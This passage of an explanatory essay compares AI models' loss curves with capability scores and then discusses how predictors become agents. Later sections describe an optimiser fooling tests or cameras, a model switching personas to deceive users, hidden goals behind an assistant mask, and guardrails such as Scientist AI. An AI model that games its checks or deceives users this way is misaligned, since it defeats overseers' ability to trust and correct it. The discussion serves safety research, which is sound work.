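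Most of this evidence is correlational, because Yu's ten models came from several companies and differed in their later training as well as their pretraining. To reduce this problem, Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical fine-tuning. The models' losses at the decisive steps were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, and after fine-tuning they solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the tasks, respectively. This agrees with Cursor's result, which also held later training fixed. However, each experiment has only three data points, and both measured loss on code or on records of agents writing it. They support the claim that a base model that predicts an agent's work better will become a better agent, but they do not show whether a lower loss on novels, news and encyclopaedias would have the same effect.

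## What the laboratories' loss curves show, and what reinforcement learning adds

Cursor's three copies of one model and the ten models that Yu and colleagues ranked are small samples of open models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published the losses of their base models, going back to GPT-3.5 and the first Claude. These figures extend the comparison between loss and ability to the strongest models, although both companies again measured loss on code.

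### Three flat years and a sharp drop

OpenAI has tracked the score since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), but first published it on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki gave figures for thirteen models. The loss on OpenAI's held-out code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz, on Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, and that the main exception in between was the larger GPT-4.5. The decline resumed with GPT-5.3. By November 2026 the loss was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 37% over the whole text, and a loss of 0.732 means a probability of 48%.

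Cotra and Denain, who analysed the series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plotted the scores by release date and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. They left the unreleased model out of the fit. The first line falls by 0.022 a year and the second by 0.156, which is 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4o's 0.904 to Astra's 0.761 would take six and a half years at the slower rate and eleven months at the faster one. The ratio is uncertain because few models came out after February 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives METR's range for the ratio as roughly four to ten.

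The size of this improvement depends on the floor, which is the lowest possible loss on this code. Aubard (2026) reports in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* that Pachocki acknowledges nobody knows this value. Suppose the loss above the floor is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15, as in the earlier scaling-law example. Going from 0.904 to 0.761 then takes about 4.5 times as much computation, or equivalent improvements in methods, if the floor is 0.2, and about 70 times as much if it is 0.6.

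Raschka would like to see the scores plotted against training computation, which would help to separate the effect of more computation from that of better methods. Methods seem to matter a great deal, at least at Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations each to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. Kaplan concludes that loss is now a much better indicator of a model's ability than training computation is.

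Pachocki links the recent drop in loss to new abilities, because OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Du and colleagues found similar thresholds, but in base models that shared the same training data, whereas OpenAI's mathematical models had also gone through RL that may have changed over the same months. Nobody could have predicted the result from the curve. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki extrapolates to a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but, according to Aubard, does not know what a model in that range could do. At the faster of METR's two rates, OpenAI's unreleased model was two and a half to four months away from that range.

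### Whether the bend is real

The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

A change of tokenizer may have distorted the comparison. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with about twice the vocabulary, and the published scores may not be corrected for this. A larger vocabulary tends to split text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for this code, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then represent an improvement of almost 6%, so the flat years could partly be a result of the tokenizer change. That change could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI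 switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

The small sample matters less because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises all the scores. A bias towards newer models is harder to rule out. Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from work such as deciding how much code to include in the training data. A developer that adds more code, or code more like its own, can lower its model's loss on a sample of the developer's code without an equal gain on anything else. Losses on several other kinds of text would show whether that has happened.

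### Two scales that do not match

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve. It shows a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude, from March 2023, which is less than half that of the best model OpenAI had in November 2026. Nobody thinks Claude 1 is the better model, but each company measures loss on its own private code, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. Differences in tokenizers, or in how much preceding text the model sees, would shift the numbers further.

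*Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, says that only the slopes of the loss curves can be compared. Even the slopes depend on what text each company samples. If half of one company's sample were standard text that every model predicts perfectly, its average loss and the yearly decline in that loss would both be half what they are on the rest of the sample. The safest comparison is between a company's recent slope and its own earlier one.

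By that test, Anthropic's curve has bent much less than OpenAI's. The figures in 机器之心 show a fall from 0.313 to 0.250 between March 2023 and April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Anthropic's released models then continued at about the same rate, reaching 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November (one passage in the article wrongly gives September). The much steeper curve that the article describes in 2026 comes mainly from models Anthropic has kept internal, the latest of which reached 0.225 in November. Including that model doubles the rate to about 0.04 a year, but it also exaggerates the change, because an internal model appears on the chart soon after training, while a released one may be months old by its release date.

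### Equal loss, unequal ability

To compare loss with ability, Kaplan used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI built the ECI to combine many benchmarks into one score, which is difficult because few models have taken all the same tests. Its solution comes from the statistics of exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the method for a related index of mathematical ability, in which the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

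$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. With $a_j = 1$, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. The fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. Epoch AI then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As with IQ, ten points may not represent the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale.

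| OpenAI model | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o1 and o3 were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which learned through RL to write out long workings before answering. They scored 15.5 and 22 points more than GPT-4o with practically the same loss. The 22 points are more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5 predicted code better than o3 did and scored 12 points lower. Anyone who used loss alone to decide which of the two was more capable would have chosen the wrong one.

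GPT-4.5's score is weaker evidence against the case for prediction when compared with GPT-4o's, since neither was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher, as expected if better prediction makes a model more capable when later training is similar. RL raised scores more than that improvement in loss did.

RL does not account for all of o3's score, however. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain over GPT-4o to RL, but a reasoning model also uses far more computation on each answer. Epoch AI notes that heavier RL, longer reasoning and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months of one another. A reasoning model needs RL to use the extra computation well, so the effects of RL and computation are hard to separate even in principle.

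Anthropic's models show both patterns in one series:

| Anthropic model | Loss on Anthropic's code | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
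| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The three Sonnets, released between June 2024 and February 2025, gained 10.5 AECI points without any visible change in loss. Among the seven models from 2026, by contrast, loss and AECI correlate at about −0.95, and each 0.01 reduction in loss goes with about 5.6 more points. Opus 5.5 and the internal model from August are the only pair out of order.

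A correlation this strong among leading models from one company is more informative than the same figure across Huang's models, which varied far more in size. But loss and scores both improved over time, as did Anthropic's RL, so the trend does not show how much of the gain came from prediction. Extending the 2026 line back to a loss of 0.279 would give a score of about 155, 15 to 25 points above the Sonnets' scores. This is a rough sign that a given base model yields more ability than it did two years earlier. AECI scores slightly favour Claude in comparisons between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

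Ivanov estimated the same effect in open-weight models, whose loss anyone can measure because their parameters can be downloaded. Among reasoning models with equal base-model perplexity, ECI rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight score (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best score rises by 10 points a year, a reasoning model released a year after another with the same perplexity would therefore score about 5 points higher. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture of other text, which makes it more convincing than a result based on code alone. The estimate covers progress after reasoning models arrived, so it excludes the initial jump from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

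### Abilities sped up at a different time

Loss and ability did not accelerate together, as they should have if loss were the main driver of ability. The best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. OpenAI's loss was flat at the time. METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. When OpenAI's loss started to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in ECI.

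The comparison has a weakness because neither scale has natural units. A sevenfold change in one could correspond to a much smaller change in the other if the relationship between them is nonlinear. Gains in ability may also lag behind gains in prediction if developers need time to learn how to train a new base model well. But an acceleration in ability while loss stayed flat cannot be due to better prediction of this code, on any scale, unless the tokenizer masked a large improvement.

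Epoch AI's April 2026 report points to reasoning models instead. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on each of four measures and checked how well they forecast later results. ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index had clearly accelerated. Two separate straight lines forecast these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. All three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent RL has not focused on. The WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch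 might have missed an acceleration.

A second acceleration is harder to explain. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since that month as before, and thought that AI's help with the company's own research had probably caused much of this, though it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

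In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer on AI nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation. Almost all of the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's ECI scores show nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's pace doubled once, and its progress was then roughly linear. On this reading, large-scale RL for reasoning caused both accelerations, and Anthropic's came about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, which were still poor in 2024.

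Anthropic's loss curve fits this explanation fairly well, because the loss of its released models fell by roughly 0.02 a year both before and after the break in ability. The curve doesn't rule out METR's explanation, since AI assistance could have improved the company's RL as easily as its pretraining.

### Whether RL creates ability or draws it out

RL can clearly raise scores at constant loss, but this does not show where the ability comes from. If Raschka and Pachocki are right that later methods mostly draw on what pretraining built, o3's advantage over GPT-4o was already latent in a base model that predicted code no better than GPT-4o's base model did.

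Researchers have tested this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A base model that solves a problem in only 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). The idea is that if a base model can solve a problem within a few hundred attempts, it already had the ability to solve it before reinforcement learning.

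Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with RL-trained versions of them on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost always solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only the first.

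Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity and found that the base models assigned high probabilities to the RL-trained models' solutions. This suggests that RL had mostly made the models favour reasoning they could already produce. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did extend the range of problems it could solve. These results are evidence that RL of the kind they tested draws out existing ability, but the models and RL runs were small by the standards of leading companies.

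With many attempts, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses will include the right one 63% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an answer only if a second model also judged the reasoning correct. Under this stricter scoring, the RL-trained model kept its lead on AIME problems even at large $k$. Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue's results, though, since a random program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

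*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Nvidia, tested whether earlier RL runs had simply been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, the trained model could solve a narrower range than before, as one would expect from Yue's results. The starting model had already learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model, so the experiment shows that RL can extend a model's range, but not that it can do so after pretraining alone.

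RL could add something new by teaching a model to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model invented functions that alter strings of letters. The functions had made-up names, so the model could not have met them in pretraining. The researchers then used RL to train the model to apply one function to the result of another. Afterwards, it could handle longer chains than any it had practised. Further training to predict correct worked solutions did not produce the same generalisation.

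Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, investigated when each side is right. They trained models from scratch on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. RL increased pass@128 only on problems that were difficult for the model but not too difficult. It added little where pretraining had already covered the material, and it could help a model apply a skill in a new setting only if pretraining had included at least some examples of that setting. This would explain why Yue's mathematics problems and ProRL's logic puzzles gave different results.

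The disagreement is partly about what counts as having an ability. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability above zero, so any solution is in the base model in the sense that it would appear after enough attempts. If a short problem takes the base model 200 attempts, it is reasonable to say that RL draws out an existing ability. But if a task takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time, it would complete the task about once in 120 billion attempts. If RL raises the rate to 98% per step, the model succeeds 36% of the time. The base model could already take every step, but it failed too often to be useful for the task.

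RL can reward only what the model produces, which limits how far it can compensate for poor prediction. At one success in 120 billion attempts, a grader that checks only the final result would have practically nothing to reward. Developers can start with shorter tasks or give credit for partial progress, but the first successes still have to come from what the model learned before RL. A base model that gives good steps higher probabilities reaches those successes sooner, which is the most direct way a better compressor could make RL more productive.

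## How a predictor becomes an agent

Reinforcement learning (RL) can reward only what a model already does some of the time, so a base model must be able to act a little like an agent before RL begins. This is a problem for the familiar safety argument that a system trained only to predict has no goals, and so has no reason to deceive anyone or resist being switched off. The argument is nearly correct about the training objective, but much less reliable about the systems people build with it.

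### The difference between a predictor and an agent

A predictor takes a history $h$ and returns a probability for everything that could come next. An agent takes a history and a goal $g$, and returns an action:

$$\text{predictor: } h \mapsto p(x \mid h), \qquad \text{agent: } (h, g) \mapsto \arg\max_a P(g \mid h, a)$$

Suppose 70% of beginners in a certain chess position take a pawn and lose their queen. A good predictor of a beginner's next move gives that capture a probability of 0.7, but an agent playing to win never makes it. The predictor's output depends on what is likely to happen, while the agent's depends on what each action would lead to.

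No real agent always finds the best action, so *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its competence. For every goal in some large set, it must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.2$, it must reach a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent would reach it 90% of the time. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an account of AI assistants from Anthropic, defines an agent more loosely, as something that has preferences about the future, reasons about the consequences of actions, and behaves in ways that bring about what it prefers.

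A pure predictor is also myopic, in the sense used in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). It makes the best prediction it can at each step, and never makes a worse one now to make later predictions easier. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to do otherwise, because the text is fixed in advance. The next token is the same whatever the model predicts, so training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

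Hubinger and colleagues write that a pure predictor would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so.

### Characters in the text

Much of the text that models learn from was written by people trying to achieve something, and much of it is about such people. Marks and colleagues had the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story in which Linda asks David, a former coworker, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Predicting what David does requires some model of what he wants and what Linda doesn't know.

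According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, this upset an older way of thinking about AI. In the 2010s, researchers debated the safety of three designs: agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out one order and wait for the next; and oracles, which only answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model is a simulator rather than any of these, and that the people and machines in its text are simulacra, or simulated characters. A simulator produces its characters without sharing their aims, just as the laws of physics govern both a burglar and a police officer without sharing the aims of either.

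A model's skill at prediction therefore does not restrict the goals of the characters it can produce. Hubinger and colleagues think this is basically right. Lower loss raises the competence of the best character the model can produce, but it does not make every character more competent, since a better predictor also imitates a bad chess player more accurately.

The simulator view explains why the same base model can write as a saint or a swindler. The view is less reassuring than it seems, because the character's words can still affect the real world. A fictional fraudster's plan could work even if the model has no goals of its own.

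### Choosing a character with a prompt

A prompt is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model wrote that, unfortunately, no single solution exists, as most real articles with that title would. When they put the words "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is a research organisation) before the same title, the model wrote an introduction saying that the report presented a full solution. The added words gave the model no new information about how to solve the problem, but they led it to infer a different author.

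Their proposal is to use powerful predictors in this way deliberately, by conditioning them on situations in which capable, well-meaning people have done useful work. Its main weakness is that people are not the only authors. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by people, while by 2022 it was almost certainly played by machines. The same inference applies to any work that is too good for a human. Suppose AI systems write 1% of the documents on some hard problem, and that one in a hundred of their documents contains a solution, compared with one in a million of those by people. The probability that an AI wrote a given solution is then

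$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.000001} \approx 99\%$$

A predictor asked for the solution will therefore continue the text as an AI would, and that AI may have goals of its own. This can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent, just as it would be unwise to trust a human researcher doing their best to imitate a malicious superintelligence.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that without a remedy, conditioning is safe only if the future was going to be safe anyway. One remedy they consider is to request only work that some conceivable group of people could have produced. This keeps the inferred author human, but it gives up the abilities that would make a superhuman predictor most useful.

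### Closing the loop

A character in a document cannot do anything until someone connects the document to the world. A harness does this in four steps:

1. The harness gives the model a goal and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. It samples tokens from the model's predictions until they form a complete command.
3. It runs the command.
4. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

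The model is unchanged, and each output may still be only a prediction of the next token. But its outputs now determine its next input, which never happened in pretraining. If the record reads like the work of a competent engineer, the most likely continuation is what such an engineer would do next, including checking the last change and trying something else if it failed. The system as a whole pursues a goal through this series of predictions, even though no single prediction does.

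Qin and colleagues' base models learned to act as agents by learning to predict what agents do, and they could repair real software bugs before any reinforcement learning.

An agent made this way can compound its own mistakes. The predictor reproduces the mistakes its character would probably make, and each one becomes part of the record it predicts from. A record with two careless errors is evidence of a careless author, so a faithful prediction would include a third. Someone who wanted the task done would take more care after the same errors.

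### What reinforcement learning changes

RL corrects this weakness by rewarding outputs for what they achieve. That removes the reason for calling the objective myopic, but the resulting model might still be a predictor underneath. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a mathematical result in favour of this possibility. Developers often add a penalty to the reward for moving away from the base model's probabilities $p$. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

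$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a base model answers a question helpfully 10% of the time, and helpful answers earn a reward of 1 and all others 0. With $\beta = 0.25$, the trained model answers helpfully 86% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$, more than 99.9%. On this account, RL acts like a very informative prompt that shows the author of the text is helpful.

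On familiar tasks, a model that predicts someone whose code passes the tests behaves much like one that looks for code that passes them. In unfamiliar situations, the imitated engineer would repair the program, while an optimiser might find a way to fool the tests. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could turn the first kind of model into the second. To predict people, who plan years ahead, a base model needs some machinery for long-term planning. RL could discard the rest of the simulated helper and use that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. They also note that after RL, models often settle on one high-scoring answer and neglect others that are just as good, which the formula does not predict.

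Marks and colleagues defend a version of the character account. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Human-like behaviour is therefore the default, and Anthropic says it would not know how to train an assistant without it. The best evidence comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code that users had asked for in good faith, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Models trained on essentially the same code did not do this when the users in the training data had asked for insecure code. Only the first case suggests that the code's author is malicious.

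In one of their experiments, a model's preference distorted its prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a message in which a user promises to flip a coin, then set a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants it favoured the outcome it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

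If the coin is fair, the trained model predicts the flip poorly. Counting only heads and tails, its expected loss is about 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for the base model. The model was writing the user's words at this point, so the Assistant's preferences affected more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues conclude that a trained model is no longer purely a predictor, though they do not think this settles where its agency lies.

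They describe a range of possibilities for whether the model has goals beyond the Assistant's. On the operating-system view, the model runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and all the goals belong to the Assistant. On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, the model has goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. A simple mechanism could also switch between personas in a way that pursues a goal none of them has. For example, a model might be able to simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The system would then be deceiving the user, even though Bob truthfully says he doesn't know.

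The character account is a better guide to current assistants than the strong shoggoth view. Trained models given text outside a chat usually continue it much as base models do, with no sign of a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues found that the character account did not get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, even though the amount of training after pretraining grew substantially. They expect, however, that much more RL would give goals outside any persona more opportunity to develop.

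### Forecasts that change the outcome

A predictor with no character in it can still affect the world if people act on its forecasts. Researchers call such forecasts performative. Abram Demski, who studies the theory of agents, explored the problem in a 2019 parable about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to predict. Its makers come to worry that it might steer events.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that can be worked through. A newspaper publishes an AI's estimate $p$ of the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing it. The true probability then becomes

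$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

A forecast $p$ is honest if it is still correct after publication, meaning $f(p) = p$. This is true for forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%. The table also shows the expected loss.

| Published forecast | Probability of a run after publication | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% | 0.302 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
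| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 93.6% | 0.252 |

A forecaster that took its own influence into account would publish a figure of about 97%, because that forecast has the lowest expected loss. The figure would be an exaggeration, and publishing it would make a run more than nine times as likely as publishing the honest forecast of 10%. The forecaster would do this even with no aim of harming the bank, because near-certain events are easier to predict and a forecaster with influence can lower its expected loss by making events more certain.

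The loss used here is a proper scoring rule, so honesty gives the best expected score when forecasts don't influence the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts do influence the outcome, no strictly proper rule always makes honesty score best. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. If a question has two possible answers and the forecaster's influence is limited, they can design a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but they show that this is impossible with three or more answers. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

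These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its forecast for the effect on its score, which ordinary pretraining does not teach. But suppose the newspaper retrains its AI after each forecast to match the frequency of bank runs that followed. If the first forecast is 50%, runs occur 47.6% of the time. That rate becomes the next forecast, and with further retraining the forecast gradually falls to 10%. If the first forecast is 70%, runs occur 71.8% of the time, and the forecast gradually rises to 90%. Each final forecast matches the rate of runs it produces, but the first forecast determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

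The debate after Demski's parable was partly about whether a predictor must have some awareness of itself for this to happen. John_Maxwell (2019) discussed the question in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, part of a series on prediction and self-awareness. A later instalment was titled *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. The retraining example supports that claim, because nothing in the newspaper's system represents its own influence.

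One safeguard is to ask for a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the people in charge commit to ignoring the forecast if a particular random number comes up, and then request the prediction for that case. The bank's depositors would have nothing to react to, so the forecast could not be self-fulfilling. Hubinger and colleagues are generally pessimistic about this safeguard, because even if nobody reads this forecast, people may still listen to other predictors.

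### An attempt to keep prediction separate

The most prominent attempt to build a powerful predictor that does not become an agent is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability, much as Solomonoff's predictor weights its programs. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, so it can report uncertainty when plausible theories conflict.

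Scientist AI differs from a language model mainly in how it treats text. A language model given the first half of a conspiracy theory predicts the second half. Scientist AI is supposed to explain why somebody wrote a sentence and separately estimate whether the sentence is true. If this works, it doesn't need to adopt the author's point of view, so it won't become an agent by playing a character.

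Bengio and colleagues want such a system to help with scientific research and to act as a guardrail for other AI. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if it exceeded a set limit. With a limit of one in 10,000, for instance, the guardrail would stop an agent from deleting a database if it estimated a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm.

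The obvious objection is that a program of a few lines could turn a good enough question-answerer into an agent:

1. Ask for ten actions that an expert pursuing the goal might take next.
2. Ask for the probability that each would lead to the goal.
3. Take the action with the highest probability, record the result and start again.

Over 20 steps, this requires only 20 lists of actions and 200 probabilities, whereas AIXI would search every possible sequence of actions. The short program can avoid that search because a good estimate of success already accounts for likely later events. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that an accurate model of the world can produce good policies for any well-defined objective, without further data from the task. Someone could therefore use the same predictor to protect a bank or ruin it.

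The objection is sound for a predictor that knows what actions cause, but accurate prediction does not guarantee this. Suppose a predictor learns from these hospital records, which leave out how ill each patient was:

| Patients | Survived with treatment | Survived without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 54 of 90 (60%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 10 (100%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
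| All | 64 of 100 (64%) | 85 of 100 (85%) |

The treatment helps both groups, but doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients. The predictor correctly gives a survival rate of 64% for treated patients and 85% for untreated ones. An agent that chose the action with the higher predicted survival rate would withhold the treatment. More records of the same kind would make these estimates more precise without changing that choice.

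Hubinger and colleagues describe another way a wrapped predictor can fail. A system might predict what cameras will show after each possible action, then choose the action that leads to the most people looking happy. It may choose one that makes people look happy on camera when they are not. More accurate predictions of what the cameras will show would make such actions easier to find.

Both failures limit how well a crude wrapper works today. A designer of Scientist AI can take little reassurance from them, though, because a system that modelled causes correctly and reported what was true instead of what the cameras showed would have neither failure and would be easier to wrap. The design could still prevent agency from arising by accident, which would be valuable, but whether someone adds it on purpose depends on who controls the system.

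### What a capable agent must know

Conversely, Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their proof is a method for extracting that model from the agent's choices.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that an observer wants to learn this figure from a robot's behaviour alone. The observer gives the robot a choice of two goals, both of which involve turning and then pressing the button ten times. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. When $k$ is 6, turning left succeeds 35% of the time, so a competent robot turns right. When $k$ is 7, turning left succeeds 62% of the time, so it turns left. The observer can infer from this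 switch that the door opens about 70% of the time.

The theorem generalises this to every action in every state. If $P$ is the true probability of some result, $\hat P$ the observer's estimate, $n$ the number of stages in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that can handle goals of 51 stages, an observer can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.11. With goals of 5,001 stages, the error is at most 0.011. The guarantee is weak for rare events. At 51 stages, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 0.01 could be off by 0.021, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might know nothing about the event.

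Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an agent that picks each action only for its immediate result, even if the agent always chooses perfectly. The need for a model of the world comes from planning over several steps.

The proof assumes a simple environment, with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent. Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which breaks the assumption about $\delta$. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed in this way, but the method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random. An agent therefore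 cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although the extracted model is less accurate. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

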